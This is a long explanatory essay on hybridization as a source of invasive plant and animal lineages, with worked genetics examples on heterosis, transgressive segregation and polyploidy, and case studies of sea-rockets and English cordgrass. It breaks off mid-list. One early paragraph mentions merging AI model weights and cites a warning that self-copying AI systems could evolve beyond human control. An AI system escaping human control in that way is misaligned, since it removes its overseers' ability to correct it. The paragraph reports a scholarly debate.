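# Hybridization as a source of new invasive lineages, in nature and among AI models

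## What hybridization is, and what is claimed about invasions

Hybridization is interbreeding between distinct lineages, and some of the plants and animals that have spread most aggressively in new territory descend from such crosses. In 1957 honeybees of an African subspecies escaped from an apiary in Brazil and interbred with European honeybees that beekeepers had brought there earlier. Their descendants, the Africanized bees, have since spread through much of the Americas. A cordgrass from eastern North America crossed with a native one on the English coast in the nineteenth century and produced a new species, *Spartina anglica*. It forms dense stands that can take over a salt marsh, while its parents have kept a limited range.

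An invasive lineage is an introduced or newly formed lineage that reproduces and spreads widely without further human help. Few introduced species become invasive. In *Hybridization as a Stimulus for the Evolution of Invasiveness in Plants?*, Ellstrand and Schierenbeck (2000) proposed that hybridization can itself produce an invasive lineage. The cases are easy to overinterpret, because evidence that an invader is a hybrid does not show that it succeeded because of hybridization.

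The question also comes up for AI models, because developers combine the trained numerical parameters (weights) of several models into one. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) describes populations of models in terms of population genetics. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) warn that AI systems able to copy themselves with heritable variation could evolve beyond human control. The philosopher Maarten Boudry thinks they expect this danger too soon.

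### Crosses and the generations after them

A species is, roughly, a group of populations whose members interbreed with one another and rarely or never with outsiders. A subspecies is a recognisably different regional form within a species that can still cross with the other forms. The line between the two is blurry, and so is the meaning of "hybrid". In *Hybridization and Its Effects*, the American botanist Stebbins (1950) gave the word a broad sense, the crossing of any two genetically unlike individuals, and a narrow one, the crossing of reproductively isolated species. He held that the offspring of the two kinds of cross differ only in degree. The useful sense for invasions lies between these and covers crosses between species (as with the cordgrass), subspecies (as with the bees) and long-separated populations.

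The offspring of a first cross are the F1 generation. Each F1 plant has half its genes from one parental lineage and half from the other, so F1 plants resemble one another about as closely as members of a parental species do. Crossing F1 plants with one another produces the F2 generation, which varies much more. The genes that differ between the two lineages segregate independently, or nearly independently, so each F2 plant has its own mixture. Stebbins thought that nobody could appreciate the variability of a large F2 without seeing one, and he noted that some of the plants look as if they have entirely new characteristics.

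Hybrids don't show every possible mixture of their parents' traits, though. The botanist Edgar Anderson crossed two ornamental tobaccos that differ in nearly every visible feature. Among 147 second-generation (F2) plants, he found none that combined the flower tube of one species with the petal lobes of the other. In most plants, the traits varied together along a range from one parent to the other. Stebbins attributed this to the same genes shaping several parts of the plant, and to genes on the same chromosome tending to be inherited together for the first few generations.

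In the wild, F2 plants are less common than backcrosses, the offspring of a hybrid and a parental lineage. This is mostly because F1 plants are few and produce little pollen, of poor quality, while the many parental plants around them produce plenty of good pollen. Most of the hybrids' seed therefore comes from parental pollen. Selection also favors backcrosses, because the parental combinations of traits have already succeeded in the local habitat.

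Repeated backcrossing can carry genes from one lineage into another, which biologists call introgression. Stebbins described it in two irises of the lower Mississippi Delta, a brick-red one from shaded river banks and a blue one from sunny tidal marshes. Where farmers had cleared woodland and partly drained the swamps, hybrids of many colours grew, but most looked like the blue iris with a few features of the red. A hybrid swarm is a population in which hybrids of many generations and mixtures have bred freely until few or no pure parents remain.

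### Why many first crosses are sterile

Most hybrids between species are sterile or less fit than their parents, as *Eukaryote hybrid genomes* (2019) points out. One common cause involves how chromosomes pair and separate. Most animals and many plants have two sets of chromosomes, one from each parent. When a cell makes eggs, sperm or pollen, each chromosome pairs with its counterpart in the other set, and the two then go to different daughter cells, so every sex cell gets one complete set.

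A plant of one species can be written AA and a plant of another BB. Their F1 hybrid is then AB. If the two species have diverged far enough, the A chromosomes have no close counterparts among the B chromosomes to pair with. When the hybrid makes sex cells, the unpaired chromosomes are distributed more or less at random, so nearly every sex cell lacks some chromosomes and has others it should not have. These cells usually die or produce no viable offspring.

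Now suppose that a cell in the hybrid copies its chromosomes and then fails to divide. The cell is AABB, and every chromosome has an identical copy to pair with. Its sex cells are all AB, and two of them make AABB again. An organism with more than two sets of chromosomes is a polyploid, and one that combines the sets of two species is an allopolyploid. Doubling also cuts the new plant off from its parents. A cross between AABB and AA gives AAB, in which the B chromosomes are once more without partners. A fertile new species can therefore appear within a generation or two. (Doubling does nothing for a hybrid whose genes, as opposed to its chromosomes, work badly together.)

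Sterility also comes in degrees, which Stebbins described with a simple model. If two species differ by *n* factors, each of which kills half of the hybrid's sex cells, the hybrid's fertility is 100/2ⁿ percent, which is 50 percent with one factor, 25 with two, and about 0.1 with ten. Because fertility never reaches zero in this model, he expected many hybrids to be almost, but not completely, sterile. He knew of some that set one seed per thousand, or per million, ovules. That may be enough for a plant that lives for decades and spreads by runners or roots. Some hybrids spread without any seed. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck list a sterile European sweet-grass, *Glyceria* × *pedicillata*, that spreads by clonal growth.

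### The hypothesis

Stebbins supplied the main premise in 1950, though he was not writing about invasive species. He argued that the outcome of a cross depends on the environment. Hybridization between well-adapted species in a stable habitat, in his view, has no lasting effect or does harm, but when conditions change fast or new habitats open up, some hybrids may survive where the parents do poorly. In 1954 he and Anderson added that human activity can bring together species that geography or ecology had kept apart. In 1992 the botanist Richard Abbott described ten sexually reproducing plant lineages that had already arisen from crosses with at least one non-native parent. Most of them had spread far beyond their place of origin.

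Ellstrand and Schierenbeck built on all three at a colloquium in January 2000 marking fifty years since Stebbins's book. They asked whether invaders are born or made. There is good evidence for "born". A history of invading elsewhere strongly predicts that a species will invade again. Biologists have also sometimes controlled an invader, such as prickly pear in Australia, by introducing one of its natural enemies, which suggests that the plant had only needed to escape its enemies to become invasive.

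Two patterns fit that picture poorly. First, many species are present for a long time before they spread. Among 184 invasive woody species in the German state of Brandenburg, the average delay between first cultivation and invasion was 131 years for shrubs and 170 years for trees. Second, many invaders, including the starling and the house sparrow in North America, became established only after several introductions.

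Both patterns make sense if the invader is a hybrid. The parental lineages first have to arrive, perhaps in separate shipments, and then meet. An allopolyploid may be invasive at once, but a population of freely crossing hybrids may need many generations for selection to favor the fitter gene combinations. Transport removes distance as a barrier to crossing. Two saltcedars, shrubs of the genus *Tamarix*, cross widely in North America and southern Africa but not in Eurasia, and *Can local adaptation explain varying patterns of herbivory tolerance* attributes this partly to their separate native ranges.

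Ellstrand and Schierenbeck extended the idea to populations of a single species. They expected crosses between moderately related parents to work best, since close relatives produce nothing new and very distant ones produce sterile or weak offspring. This version can be tested by measuring genetic variation. A few founders should carry little of it, but a population that mixes founders from several sources should carry more than its source populations do. They found two weeds that fit this prediction, *Echium plantagineum* in Australia and cheatgrass in North America.

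The long delays and repeated introductions could have causes other than hybridization. A tree that takes decades to set seed will show little spread for a long time whatever its ancestry, and repeated introductions also bring in more individuals and more chances of landing somewhere suitable. *Invasion triangle* raises a more general objection, that invasiveness seems to evolve in some invasions and not in others, so citing its evolution can look like an after-the-fact explanation. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck's own claim was modest. They collected 28 plant examples, said that only a fraction of crosses lead to invasiveness, and pointed to other routes, such as the single mutation that apparently made rose clover invasive in California.

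### What a cross can lead to

"Hybrid invader" covers genetically very different outcomes. The most clear-cut is a new allopolyploid species, such as English cordgrass, because it no longer exchanges genes freely with its parents. California's wild radish, which descends from the cultivated radish and a weedy relative, is instead a hybrid swarm, a freely crossing mixture without that barrier.

An invader can also gain a few foreign genes by introgression and remain recognisably the same species. *Rhododendron ponticum* grows in parts of Britain much colder than its Iberian home, and Ellstrand and Schierenbeck connect this with past crosses to a cold-tolerant North American rhododendron. The evidence is suggestive but only correlational. Introgression is adaptive only if selection favours the incoming genes, and many genes that cross over have no useful effect.

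Hybridization can also absorb a native lineage into an invading one, a process called genetic swamping. When invaders far outnumber natives, most of the natives' offspring are hybrids, most of the hybrids' offspring are backcrosses to the invader, and the native share of the genome shrinks each generation. Numbers alone can cause this, even if the hybrids have no advantage. Swamping can also occur alongside the other outcomes, since a swarm may form while the native lineage disappears.

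Hybridization often has little effect. *Occasional hybridization between a native and invasive Senecio species in Australia* notes that crosses between neighbouring species may be too rare to have a lasting effect on either, and concludes that hybridization is unlikely to explain any invasive success of the groundsels it examined.

### Three claims that need different evidence

Much of the confusion about hybrid invaders comes from running these together:

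1. The invader has hybrid ancestry.
2. The hybrid outperforms both of its parents.
3. Hybridization caused the invasion.

The first claim can be true without the other two. The third can also be true without the second, because a hybrid that outperforms only one parent may still spread in a region that the better parent never reached.

Ancestry is now the easiest to establish, but appearance alone is not enough evidence. An intermediate appearance can arise without a cross, and real hybrids often don't look as expected. Ellstrand and Schierenbeck therefore asked for chromosome counts, protein variants or DNA typical of each parent, or for partial sterility or a match with a hybrid that researchers had made from the parental species. They set aside about two dozen candidates, mostly because the only evidence was appearance. Genetic markers can also correct earlier identifications. European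 botanists long listed one bur-marigold as a North American species, until work summarised in *Plant Invasion Research in Russia* showed that it was a set of hybrids and backcrosses between a native European plant and an American invader. It competes less well than its invasive parent.

*Associations between genomic ancestry, genome size and capitula morphology* found extensive introgression and many later-generation hybrids in meadow knapweed, an invasive plant of eastern North America. It says only that hybridization could make the plants more invasive if the hybrids turn out to be fitter or more variable in ways that selection can act on.

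To show that a hybrid is superior to its parents, researchers have to grow all three side by side in a common garden experiment, so that lasting differences come from inheritance and not from the site. In 2000, Ellstrand and Schierenbeck knew of one such study among their 28 cases. They used a looser test of invasiveness, counting a hybrid if it replaced a parent or occupied a habitat where neither parent grew. That test is reasonable for finding cases, but a hybrid can replace a parent because it arrived in greater numbers or because people disturbed the ground.

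Whether a hybrid seems superior also depends on which parent it is compared with. Variable-leaf watermilfoil, an invasive water plant in the northeastern United States, occurs there as two introduced pure lineages as well as hybrids. *Hybridization, cryptic diversity, and invasiveness in introduced variable-leaf watermilfoil* found that the hybrids were significantly larger than one pure lineage but not significantly larger than the other. If the researchers had sampled only the smaller lineage, they would have reported that the hybrid was superior. In other cases, mixing has little effect. When two European outbreaks of the western corn rootworm, a beetle, met and interbred, *No Clear Effect of Admixture between Two European Invading Outbreaks* found no overall change in traits related to fitness, apart from an effect on survival under starvation that depended on sex and location.

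Causation is the hardest claim to establish, because it depends on what would have happened without the cross. Repeated introductions and disturbed land favour both invasion and crossing, so the two can occur together without one causing the other. Invasion can also lead to crossing, since a lineage that is already spreading meets more relatives to cross with. The strongest evidence would come from comparable places where the same parents arrived but only some populations crossed. English cordgrass could not have invaded without the cross, because the species did not exist before it, but it remains unclear which consequence of the cross made it spread.

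For most other invaders, the first thing to check is the timing of hybridization, though it can be hard to interpret. According to *Resolving the genetic paradox of invasions*, bighead and silver carp had reproducing populations in Arkansas, Illinois and Missouri by the late 1980s and early 1990s, while biologists first found hybrids in the late 1990s. These dates suggest that the carp established themselves without crossing, but the study also found a high proportion of later-generation hybrids, a sign that crossing had been going on for a long time. It argues that the new gene combinations helped the fish reach high densities across the Mississippi basin, which could be true of the later expansion even if the first populations did not need them.

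## Theory: how a cross can outdo both parents

If every gene added its own fixed amount to a trait, a first-generation (F1) hybrid would fall halfway between its parents and could never beat the better one. A hybrid can beat both parents only if some gene effects do not add up this way, or if sexual reproduction has reshuffled the parents' genes in a later generation. How long the advantage lasts depends on which of these produced it.

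Each gene has a fixed place on a chromosome, its locus, and often comes in several versions, or alleles. A plant with two sets of chromosomes has two copies of each gene. If the copies are the same allele, the plant is homozygous at that locus, and if they differ, it is heterozygous. A recessive allele shows its effect only when the plant is homozygous for it, because a single copy of a dominant allele hides it.

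### Masking harmful recessives

Heterosis is the superior performance of hybrids over their parents, usually strongest in the F1. The oldest genetic explanation, which *Molecular dissection of heterosis in cereal roots and their rhizosphere* credits to Charles Davenport and Donald Jones, is based on how harmful mutations persist. Selection quickly removes a harmful dominant allele because it affects every carrier, but a harmful recessive allele can persist for a long time because it does no damage in heterozygous plants. For this reason, Labroo, Studer and Rutkoski (2021), in *Heterosis and Hybrid Crop Breeding*, expect most harmful alleles in a population to be recessive.

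These alleles do the most damage in small founding populations. The founders' descendants soon have mostly relatives to mate with, and mating between relatives makes harmful recessives homozygous, as *An experimental field study of inbreeding depression in an outcrossing invasive plant* explains. By chance, a harmful allele may even replace the normal one throughout a small population. Populations with separate histories usually end up with different harmful alleles.

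Suppose two lineages are each homozygous for harmful recessive alleles at three loci, with none of the loci shared between them. Each such locus reduces a plant's fitness (its expected number of surviving offspring, relative to an unaffected plant) by 10 percent, and the reductions multiply, so each parent has a fitness of 0.9³, or 0.729. The F1 inherits a working allele from one parent or the other at all six loci, so its fitness is 1.0, 37 percent above either parent's.

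If the F1 plants mate with one another at random, a quarter of the F2 plants are homozygous for the harmful allele at each of the six loci. The average fitness is then 0.975 per locus and 0.975⁶, or 0.859, over six unlinked loci. About half of the F1's gain is lost in one generation, which matches the general result Labroo and colleagues give for a cross between two randomly mating populations. Further random mating doesn't lower the average, but continued self-fertilisation does, because it eventually makes every locus homozygous, as often for the harmful allele as for the good one. The average then falls to 0.95⁶, or 0.735, which is hardly better than the original parents.

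These averages leave out the variation among plants. About 18 percent of the F2 plants (0.75⁶) are not homozygous for a harmful allele at any locus, and they are as fit as the F1. If the F2 plants and their descendants fertilise themselves until every line breeds true, one line in 64 will have lost all six harmful alleles. *Unlocking the mystery of heterosis opens the era of intelligent rice breeding* likewise notes that if masking explains heterosis in crops, an inbred line could in theory match the hybrid, though breeding one would take a lot of time and work. In a wild population, selection removes the harmful alleles, so a cross can leave a lasting improvement after the F1's vigour has faded, provided the population is large enough and survives long enough.

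How much heterosis researchers report also depends on what they compare the hybrid with. Geneticists usually measure mid-parent heterosis, the difference between the hybrid and the average of its parents. *Heterosis goes underground* notes that breeders tend to use the term to mean that the hybrid outperforms its better parent. If the parents score 0.6 and 1.0 and the hybrid scores 0.9, the hybrid shows mid-parent heterosis because it exceeds the average of 0.8, but it still scores lower than the better parent. Only the breeders' measure supports the claim that a hybrid outperforms both parents.

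Some of the gain may come from avoiding inbreeding rather than from crossing two lineages. An inbred plant may have better offspring with any unrelated mate, including one from its own population. *Investigating the genetic load of an emblematic invasive species*, on the harlequin ladybird, recommends comparing offspring of crosses between populations with outbred offspring from within each population. It concludes that mixing probably did not contribute much to the ladybird's success.

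### Overdominance and interactions between genes

Under overdominance, heterozygotes at a locus are fitter than either homozygote, whereas masking assumes that one allele at each locus is better than the other. Suppose a plant with two different alleles has a fitness of 1.0 and a plant with two copies of either allele has 0.9. No true-breeding line can then match the hybrid, however long selection continues, because a line breeds true only if it is homozygous.

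Tomato provides at least one good example of a single overdominant gene. *One Hundred Years of Progress and Pitfalls* describes how plants with one working and one defective copy of a flowering gene yield considerably more than plants with two copies of either kind. *Heterosis goes underground* regards such genes as exceptions. Two neighbouring genes can also look like a single overdominant gene if each has a harmful recessive allele, one on the chromosome from the mother and the other on the chromosome from the father, because the pair is inherited as a unit. In this case, called pseudo-overdominance, the benefit comes from good alleles masking the harmful ones. A rare exchange between the two chromosomes can put both good alleles on one of them, and selection can then fix the gain.

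Heterosis can also come from interactions between genes at different loci, called epistasis. The simplest case doesn't require the genes to interact biochemically. Labroo and colleagues note that a trait can show heterosis if it is a function of several component traits, even when each component is purely additive. For example, if one parent has 100 fruits with 2 seeds each and the other has 20 fruits with 10 seeds each, both produce 200 seeds. A hybrid that is exactly intermediate in both traits has 60 fruits with 6 seeds each, and produces 360 seeds.

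Researchers still dispute how much each mechanism contributes. *The genetic mechanism of heterosis utilization in maize improvement* attributed 89.2 percent of the heterosis loci it found in maize to gene interactions and only about 5.4 percent to simple dominance. These figures understate the role of masking, because much of the interaction the paper describes is an indirect form of it, in which a harmful allele at one locus suppresses a useful gene at another until the cross supplies a good allele at the first. Other work leans towards masking at many loci, though most experiments have little power to detect interactions. *Unraveling novel mechanisms controlling heterosis in seeds* treats the three mechanisms as acting together, which seems the sensible default.

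Whether heterosis helps an invader depends on which traits show it and on the environment. Crosses between the *indica* and *japonica* subspecies of rice are more vigorous than their parents but less fertile, and mules show the same pattern. Maize hybrids usually show more heterosis under stress, even though they yield less overall in those conditions. A tall, fast-growing hybrid therefore does not necessarily leave more descendants, and a result from a well-watered greenhouse may not hold on a dry roadside.

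### Transgressive segregation

Some hybrids exceed both parents without masking, overdominance or interaction. For example, suppose a trait such as salt tolerance is affected by four unlinked loci, each with a "plus" allele that adds one point and a "minus" allele that adds nothing. One parent is homozygous for the plus allele at the first two loci and for the minus allele at the last two. The other parent has the reverse, so each scores 4. The F1 has one plus allele at each locus and also scores 4, so it shows no heterosis.

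The F2 plants draw their eight alleles at random, like eight tosses of a coin:

| Score | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F2 plants in 256 | 1 | 8 | 28 | 56 | 70 | 56 | 28 | 8 | 1 |

The average is still 4, but 93 plants in 256 score above both parents, and one in 256 scores 8. This is transgressive segregation, in which later hybrid generations show trait values outside the range of both parents. The plant that scores 8 is homozygous for the plus allele at every locus, so all of its offspring also score 8 if it fertilises itself or mates with another such plant. Selection can therefore fix this gain, which it cannot do with overdominance.

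A plant with the top score may take a while to appear, however, because a population needs about 770 F2 plants to have a 95 percent chance of producing at least one. With twelve loci, and each parent carrying the plus alleles at six of them, only one F2 plant in nearly 17 million would have the top combination. A real population would reach it gradually, as plants with scores of 5, 6 and 7 crossed and left more offspring than the rest. This is one reason a freely crossing hybrid population might take many generations to become invasive, as Ellstrand and Schierenbeck proposed. Meanwhile, the population has to bear the loss from the 93 plants in 256 that are worse than either parent.

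The example works because the plus alleles were split between the parents. If one parent had all of them, it would score 8 and the other 0, and no descendant could exceed the better one. Rieseberg, Archer and Wayne (1999), in *Transgressive segregation, adaptation and speciation*, surveyed 171 studies of segregating hybrid populations in plants and animals. At least one trait was transgressive in 155 of the studies (91 percent), and 44 percent of the 1,229 traits were transgressive overall. They found that the genetic evidence from plants pointed mainly to alleles split in this way.

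The survey shows that extreme traits are common in hybrids, but not that they are useful. A trait counts as transgressive whether it falls above or below the parents' range. Transgression was also most frequent in crosses within a species between inbred, domesticated plants, and least frequent in crosses between wild, outbred animal species, so hybrid invaders with wild parents do not match the conditions in which it was most common.

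Selection that steadily pushes a trait in one direction within a lineage also limits transgression, because most of the loci affecting the trait change in that direction and leave few opposing alleles for a cross to recombine. In *Directional selection is the primary cause of phenotypic diversification*, Rieseberg, Widmer and colleagues examined 572 traits from 86 studies and found significantly fewer loci with opposing effects than expected if the traits had drifted without selection. A cross between two species that reached the same height through different genetic changes is therefore more likely to produce transgressive offspring than a cross between a tall species and a short one.

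Genetic distance between the parents also seems to help, up to a point. *Phenotypic novelty in experimental hybrids is predicted by the genetic distance* reports on seven kinds of cross between species of cichlid fish. The hybrids exceeded the parental range of body shape by 14 percent on average, with a standard deviation of 13, and by more when the parents were more distantly related. But these were F1 hybrids, and the additive example gives no novelty in the F1 when the parents breed true. Something else must have contributed, such as gene interactions or variation within the parental species. An unusual body shape may or may not help a fish survive.

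### How a hybrid can keep its vigour

Sexual reproduction creates new combinations of genes and also breaks them up. A lineage that acquires a good hybrid genotype can preserve it if it stops reproducing sexually, or if it keeps two different sets of chromosomes together from one generation to the next.

Clonal growth does the first, because every plantlet, runner or root fragment has the same genes as the plant it came from. A clone of the F1 in the first worked example therefore keeps a fitness of 1.0 indefinitely. Clonal growth also preserves overdominant combinations, and it needs neither fertile pollen nor a mate. *The winner takes it all* (Pascual-Díaz, Besolí and colleagues, 2025) describes what may be the most extreme case. *Kalanchoe* × *houghtonii*, or mother of millions, is a garden hybrid of two succulents from Madagascar. It drops plantlets from the edges of its leaves, at densities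 of 1,000 to 2,000 per square metre, and has reached every continent except Antarctica in about 80 years. The researchers sequenced 57 plants of the hybrid, its parents and close relatives, including old herbarium specimens, and found that a single genotype with four sets of chromosomes dominates the invasive populations worldwide.

This shows how widely one hybrid genotype can spread without sex, but it is weaker evidence that the cross made the plant superior, because the parents also produce plantlets on their leaves and gardeners have carried the hybrid around the world. Another form from the same two parents, apparently with three sets of chromosomes, is much less invasive, so hybrid ancestry was clearly not enough by itself. The particular genotype or its chromosome number must have mattered. A clone also has little new variation for selection to act on if conditions change.

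Allopolyploidy preserves the combination in a plant that still reproduces by seed. In the earlier example with six harmful loci, the A set has working alleles at three loci and the B set at the other three. An AABB plant's sex cells are all AB, so every seed gets two A sets and two B sets and has working alleles at all six loci. The average fitness is 1.0 in the first generation after doubling and still 1.0 in the hundredth. Geneticists call this fixed heterozygosity, although the plant is homozygous within each pair of chromosomes and the difference that matters is between the A and B sets.

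*The Role of Interspecific Hybridisation in Adaptation and Speciation*, a review of groundsels and ragworts, draws the same contrast between hybrids with and without doubled chromosomes. In hybrids without doubling, heterozygosity declines over the generations. The argument depends on A and B chromosomes never pairing with each other, which is not always true in a young polyploid. It also covers only one effect of doubling, and *Genomic investigations of successful invasions* lists others, including greater resistance to stress and changes in which parent's copy of a gene is more active. Fixed heterosis is therefore one of several possible explanations for a vigorous allopolyploid.

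### What a cross can cost

Genes that work well in their own lineage may work badly together. When an ancestral population splits in two, a new allele, *A*, may become universal in one half, and a new allele at another locus, *B*, may become universal in the other. Each works well in its own genetic background, but selection has never acted on *A* and *B* together, and some such pairs are harmful in combination. Biologists call these Dobzhansky–Muller incompatibilities.

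The F1 is affected if one copy of each allele is enough to cause the clash. If the clash requires two copies of each, the F1 is healthy but one in 16 F2 plants is affected. With ten independent pairs of such loci, 48 percent of the F2 (1 − (15/16)¹⁰) would have at least one clash. A healthy F1 followed by weak or infertile later generations is called hybrid breakdown. The same cross can show heterosis in the F1 and breakdown in the F2, so an experiment that stops at the F1 may suggest the opposite of the long-term outcome.

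Hybrid sterility can evolve before the parent populations look very different. *Rapid evolution of post-zygotic reproductive isolation is widespread in Arctic plant lineages* describes crosses within six Arctic plant species. Botanists often see little difference between populations of these species on opposite sides of the Arctic. Of 477 F1 hybrids whose parents grew at least 427 kilometres apart, 219 had less than 20 percent fertile pollen. In one of the species, the populations seem to have diverged during the last ice age or even after it.

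A cross can also break up local adaptation. If a northern population flowers early and a southern one late, their offspring may flower at a time that suits neither place. Recently introduced plants have less to lose because they have not yet adapted to their new home, but the risk may return later. *Natural selection and outbreeding depression* found that crosses within the introduced range gave the fastest population growth, and that mixing with native-range plants may do established introduced populations serious harm. The balance of harm and benefit varies widely from cross to cross. Keller and Taylor (2010) found more than twice the fruit production in mixed-ancestry plants of a weedy *Silene*, while Hahn and Rieseberg (2016), in *Genetic admixture and heterosis may enhance the invasiveness of common ragweed*, found effects ranging from strong heterosis to a slight loss.

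A healthy, fertile hybrid can be superior in every respect and still leave almost no fertile descendants if it is the only one of its kind. If the first AABB plant in a meadow with 99 AA plants cannot fertilise itself and insects move at random, nearly all the pollen that reaches it comes from AA plants, and the resulting AAB offspring are mostly sterile. Self-fertilisation or clonal growth gets round this problem, and so do long life and a good deal of luck.

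### Spread without superiority

Pure species face the same difficulty when only a few individuals reach a new place. In an Allee effect, individuals do worse because there are too few of them. *The spread of non‐native species* explains that if the effect is strong, the population shrinks whenever its density is below a threshold, even in an otherwise favourable habitat. In the extreme case, a single founder that cannot fertilise itself sets no seed.

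In *Hybridization can facilitate species invasions, even without enhancing local adaptation* (2016), Mesgaran, Lewis and colleagues asked whether a related species already living there could get such a founder past the threshold. They simulated plant populations, including survival and reproduction, breeding systems, trait inheritance and pollinator behaviour. Their test case was two sea-rockets, annual plants of sandy beaches. *Cakile edentula*, from eastern North America, can fertilise itself and colonised much of the Australian coast first. *Cakile maritima*, from Europe, the Middle East and North Africa, mostly cannot fertilise itself. It arrived later but has replaced *C. edentula* on most southern and eastern Australian beaches.

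In the model, a few *C. maritima* plants reach a beach full of *C. edentula*, where they have hardly any mates of their own species. Insects carry some of their pollen to the residents, which then set hybrid seed. In the next generation, many more plants carry the newcomers' genes, and those plants can mate with the newcomers, with later arrivals and with each other. If pollinators tend to move between plants that look alike, the hybrids that most resemble *C. maritima* cross mostly with one another and with *C. maritima*. Each backcross to *C. maritima* halves the resident's share of the genome, from 1/2 in the F1 to 1/4, 1/8 and so on, leaving under 2 percent after five backcrosses. By then the beach has a population that is effectively *C. maritima* and dense enough for its members to find mates.

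Hybrids in this process don't have to be fitter than their parents. Even a hybrid with half the normal fertility would help a lone founder, which would otherwise produce no seed. Crossing is temporary, and hybrids are rare or absent at the end. Mesgaran and colleagues found that the historical rates of replacement fit the model, though they could not rule out other causes.

Pollinator preferences and the plants' breeding systems are among the factors that affect the result most, according to *Inheritance of breeding system in Cakile (Brassicaceae) following hybridization* (Li, Mesgaran and colleagues, 2020). If insects visited plants at random, most pollen would come from the residents, the hybrids would backcross with them, and the newcomers' genes would be diluted away. The original model had to assume how hybrids inherit their breeding system, so Li and colleagues measured it. They crossed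 the two sea-rockets by hand in both directions, raised F1, F2 and backcross plants, and tested whether each could fertilise itself.

Crosses worked better with *C. maritima* as the father than as the mother. In the wild, hybrid seed would therefore form mainly on the residents, using up ovules that could have produced more residents. Far fewer hybrids could fertilise themselves than expected if a single recessive gene controlled this ability (a quarter of the F2). Most had to mate with another plant, so they would continue to backcross. With these results in place of the assumptions, the simulation predicted even faster replacement. The experiment did not test the pollinators' role, because the researchers pollinated the plants themselves.

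There is also some genetic evidence of the crossing. Some populations that look entirely like *C. maritima* have chloroplasts from *C. edentula*. Chloroplasts usually come from the mother alone, so this would be expected if *C. maritima* pollen fertilised the resident *C. edentula* and then their hybrid daughters, generation after generation.

The idea also applies to animals. Pfennig, Kelly and Pierce (2016) point out in *Hybridization as a facilitator of species range expansion* that many animals will mate with another species rather than not mate at all, which can keep a small population going at the edge of its range. *Twin introductions by independent invader mussel lineages* raises the same possibility for marine invaders.

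Spread is therefore poor evidence that an invader is superior. In the model, the successful invader on the Australian beaches carries traces of the resident's DNA left over from a mate shortage, and these traces do not benefit the plants that have them. Hybridization would have caused the invasion there without producing a hybrid that outperforms either parent. A botanist who visited after the replacement and found the traces could easily conclude that the invader had picked up useful local genes.

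Other evidence could better distinguish the two explanations. If new variation from crossing drove the spread, Pfennig and colleagues expect populations that hybridized to be fitter than those that did not, with new traits that trace back to the incoming genes. If crossing only solved a mate shortage, the two kinds of population should do equally well once they are dense, and plants from them should perform alike in a common garden. The mate-shortage explanation also predicts that small groups of founders should establish themselves more often on beaches where the other species is already growing than on empty ones. This is a useful test because the other species is a competitor, which would normally make it harder for founders to establish themselves.

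## New species with a dated origin: cordgrass and goatsbeards

Biologists have to reconstruct the origin of most hybrid invaders from DNA, long after the cross happened. A few allopolyploids are so young that herbarium specimens date their origin to within a few decades, and their parents can still be compared with them. English cordgrass, *Spartina anglica*, is the best known of these and has spread the furthest. Two goatsbeards in the northwestern United States arose in the same way, many times, and have stayed fairly local.

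### From Southampton Water to a fertile species

Until the early nineteenth century Britain had only one cordgrass, the small native *S. maritima*. The taller *S. alterniflora*, from the Atlantic coast of North America, probably arrived in ships' ballast. *Spartina anglica*, a collection of research reviews edited by Gray and Benham (1990), dates its first record in the Southampton area to about 1816. Natural England's *Spartina anglica and its management in estuarine Natura 2000 sites* (2016) cites a published report from 1836. By then *S. maritima* was disappearing from most of the estuary, but the two species may have grown together near the village of Hythe for about 70 years.

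At some point pollen from *S. maritima* fertilised *S. alterniflora*. The first known specimen of the hybrid comes from Hythe in 1870 (Kuderová, Húska and colleagues, 2026, *Nucleolar dominance arises in Spartina homoploid hybrids and persists after allopolyploidization*). The brothers Henry and James Groves at first took such plants for a form of *S. maritima*, then named them *S.* × *townsendii* in 1880. The hybrid is almost sterile, but as a perennial that spreads by underground stems, it could persist until its chromosomes doubled.

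Nobody observed the doubling, and published dates for it differ by about 20 years. Payet, Kabir and colleagues (2026) date it to about 1870 in *The saltmarsh cordgrass Spartina anglica has novel genomic features that contribute to abiotic stress tolerance*. Gray and Benham's volume suggests about 1890, and Giraud, Lima and colleagues (2021) give the end of the nineteenth century in *Gene and Transposable Element Expression Evolution Following Recent and Past Polyploidy Events*. Gray, Marshall and Raybould (1991) report in *A Century of Evolution in Spartina anglica* that the first specimen of the fertile species is from Lymington, west of Southampton, in 1892.

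Cordgrass began to spread much faster along the south coast at the end of the century, as one would expect once it could set seed, and this supports the later date. The 1870 date coincides with the first specimen of the sterile hybrid, which does not show when a fertile plant appeared. However, a fertile plant could easily have gone unnoticed for years. The sterile and fertile forms look so alike that Kuderová and colleagues had to measure the DNA content of their plants to tell them apart, and botanists only began to treat them as separate in the 1950s and 1960s. The specimens show only that the fertile form had appeared by 1892.

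| Plant | Chromosomes | Origin | Fertility |
|---|---|---|---|
| *S. maritima* | 60 | native European parent | fertile |
| *S. alterniflora* | 62 | American parent | fertile |
| *S.* × *townsendii* | 62 | first cross, England | almost sterile |
| *S.* × *neyrautii* | 62 | first cross, France | sterile |
| *S. anglica* | 120–124 | doubled *S.* × *townsendii* | fertile, but seed set varies widely |

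These counts are consistent with a hybrid origin, but they don't prove it. An earlier study had given the parents 56 and 70 chromosomes, and in the 1960s the botanist C. J. Marchant corrected the numbers to 60 and 62. His correction meant that a plant with about 120 chromosomes might be a doubled form of one parent, with no cross involved.

Gray and Benham's volume reports a test that rules this out. Different versions of an enzyme move different distances through a gel under an electric current, so each species has its own pattern of bands. In all five enzyme systems shown, *S. anglica* had the bands of both parents, which could not have come from doubling one parent's chromosomes. The hybrid ancestry of *S. anglica* is therefore about as well supported as such claims can be, even though, as of 1990, nobody had managed to cross the two parents experimentally or to make the sterile hybrid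 double its chromosomes.

### Eight, twelve or sixteen sets

Botanists agree on the number of chromosomes, but papers published in 2026 give different counts of the ancestral sets. In the traditional view, each cordgrass set has ten chromosomes. Each parent would then have six sets and *S. anglica* twelve, which is how Payet and colleagues describe it.

Milin, Lima and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent polyploidy and descending dysploidy as plant genome shapers*, reached a different answer by comparing both parents with rice and other grasses. (They call the cordgrasses *Sporobolus*, a larger genus into which some botanists have moved them.) If the parents had six sets, a typical stretch of a rice chromosome should have three counterparts in each parent's basic genome, the content of one sex cell. Milin and colleagues found four. They reconstruct the history like this:

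1. An ancestor had ten chromosomes in each sex cell.
2. Its genome doubled, giving twenty.
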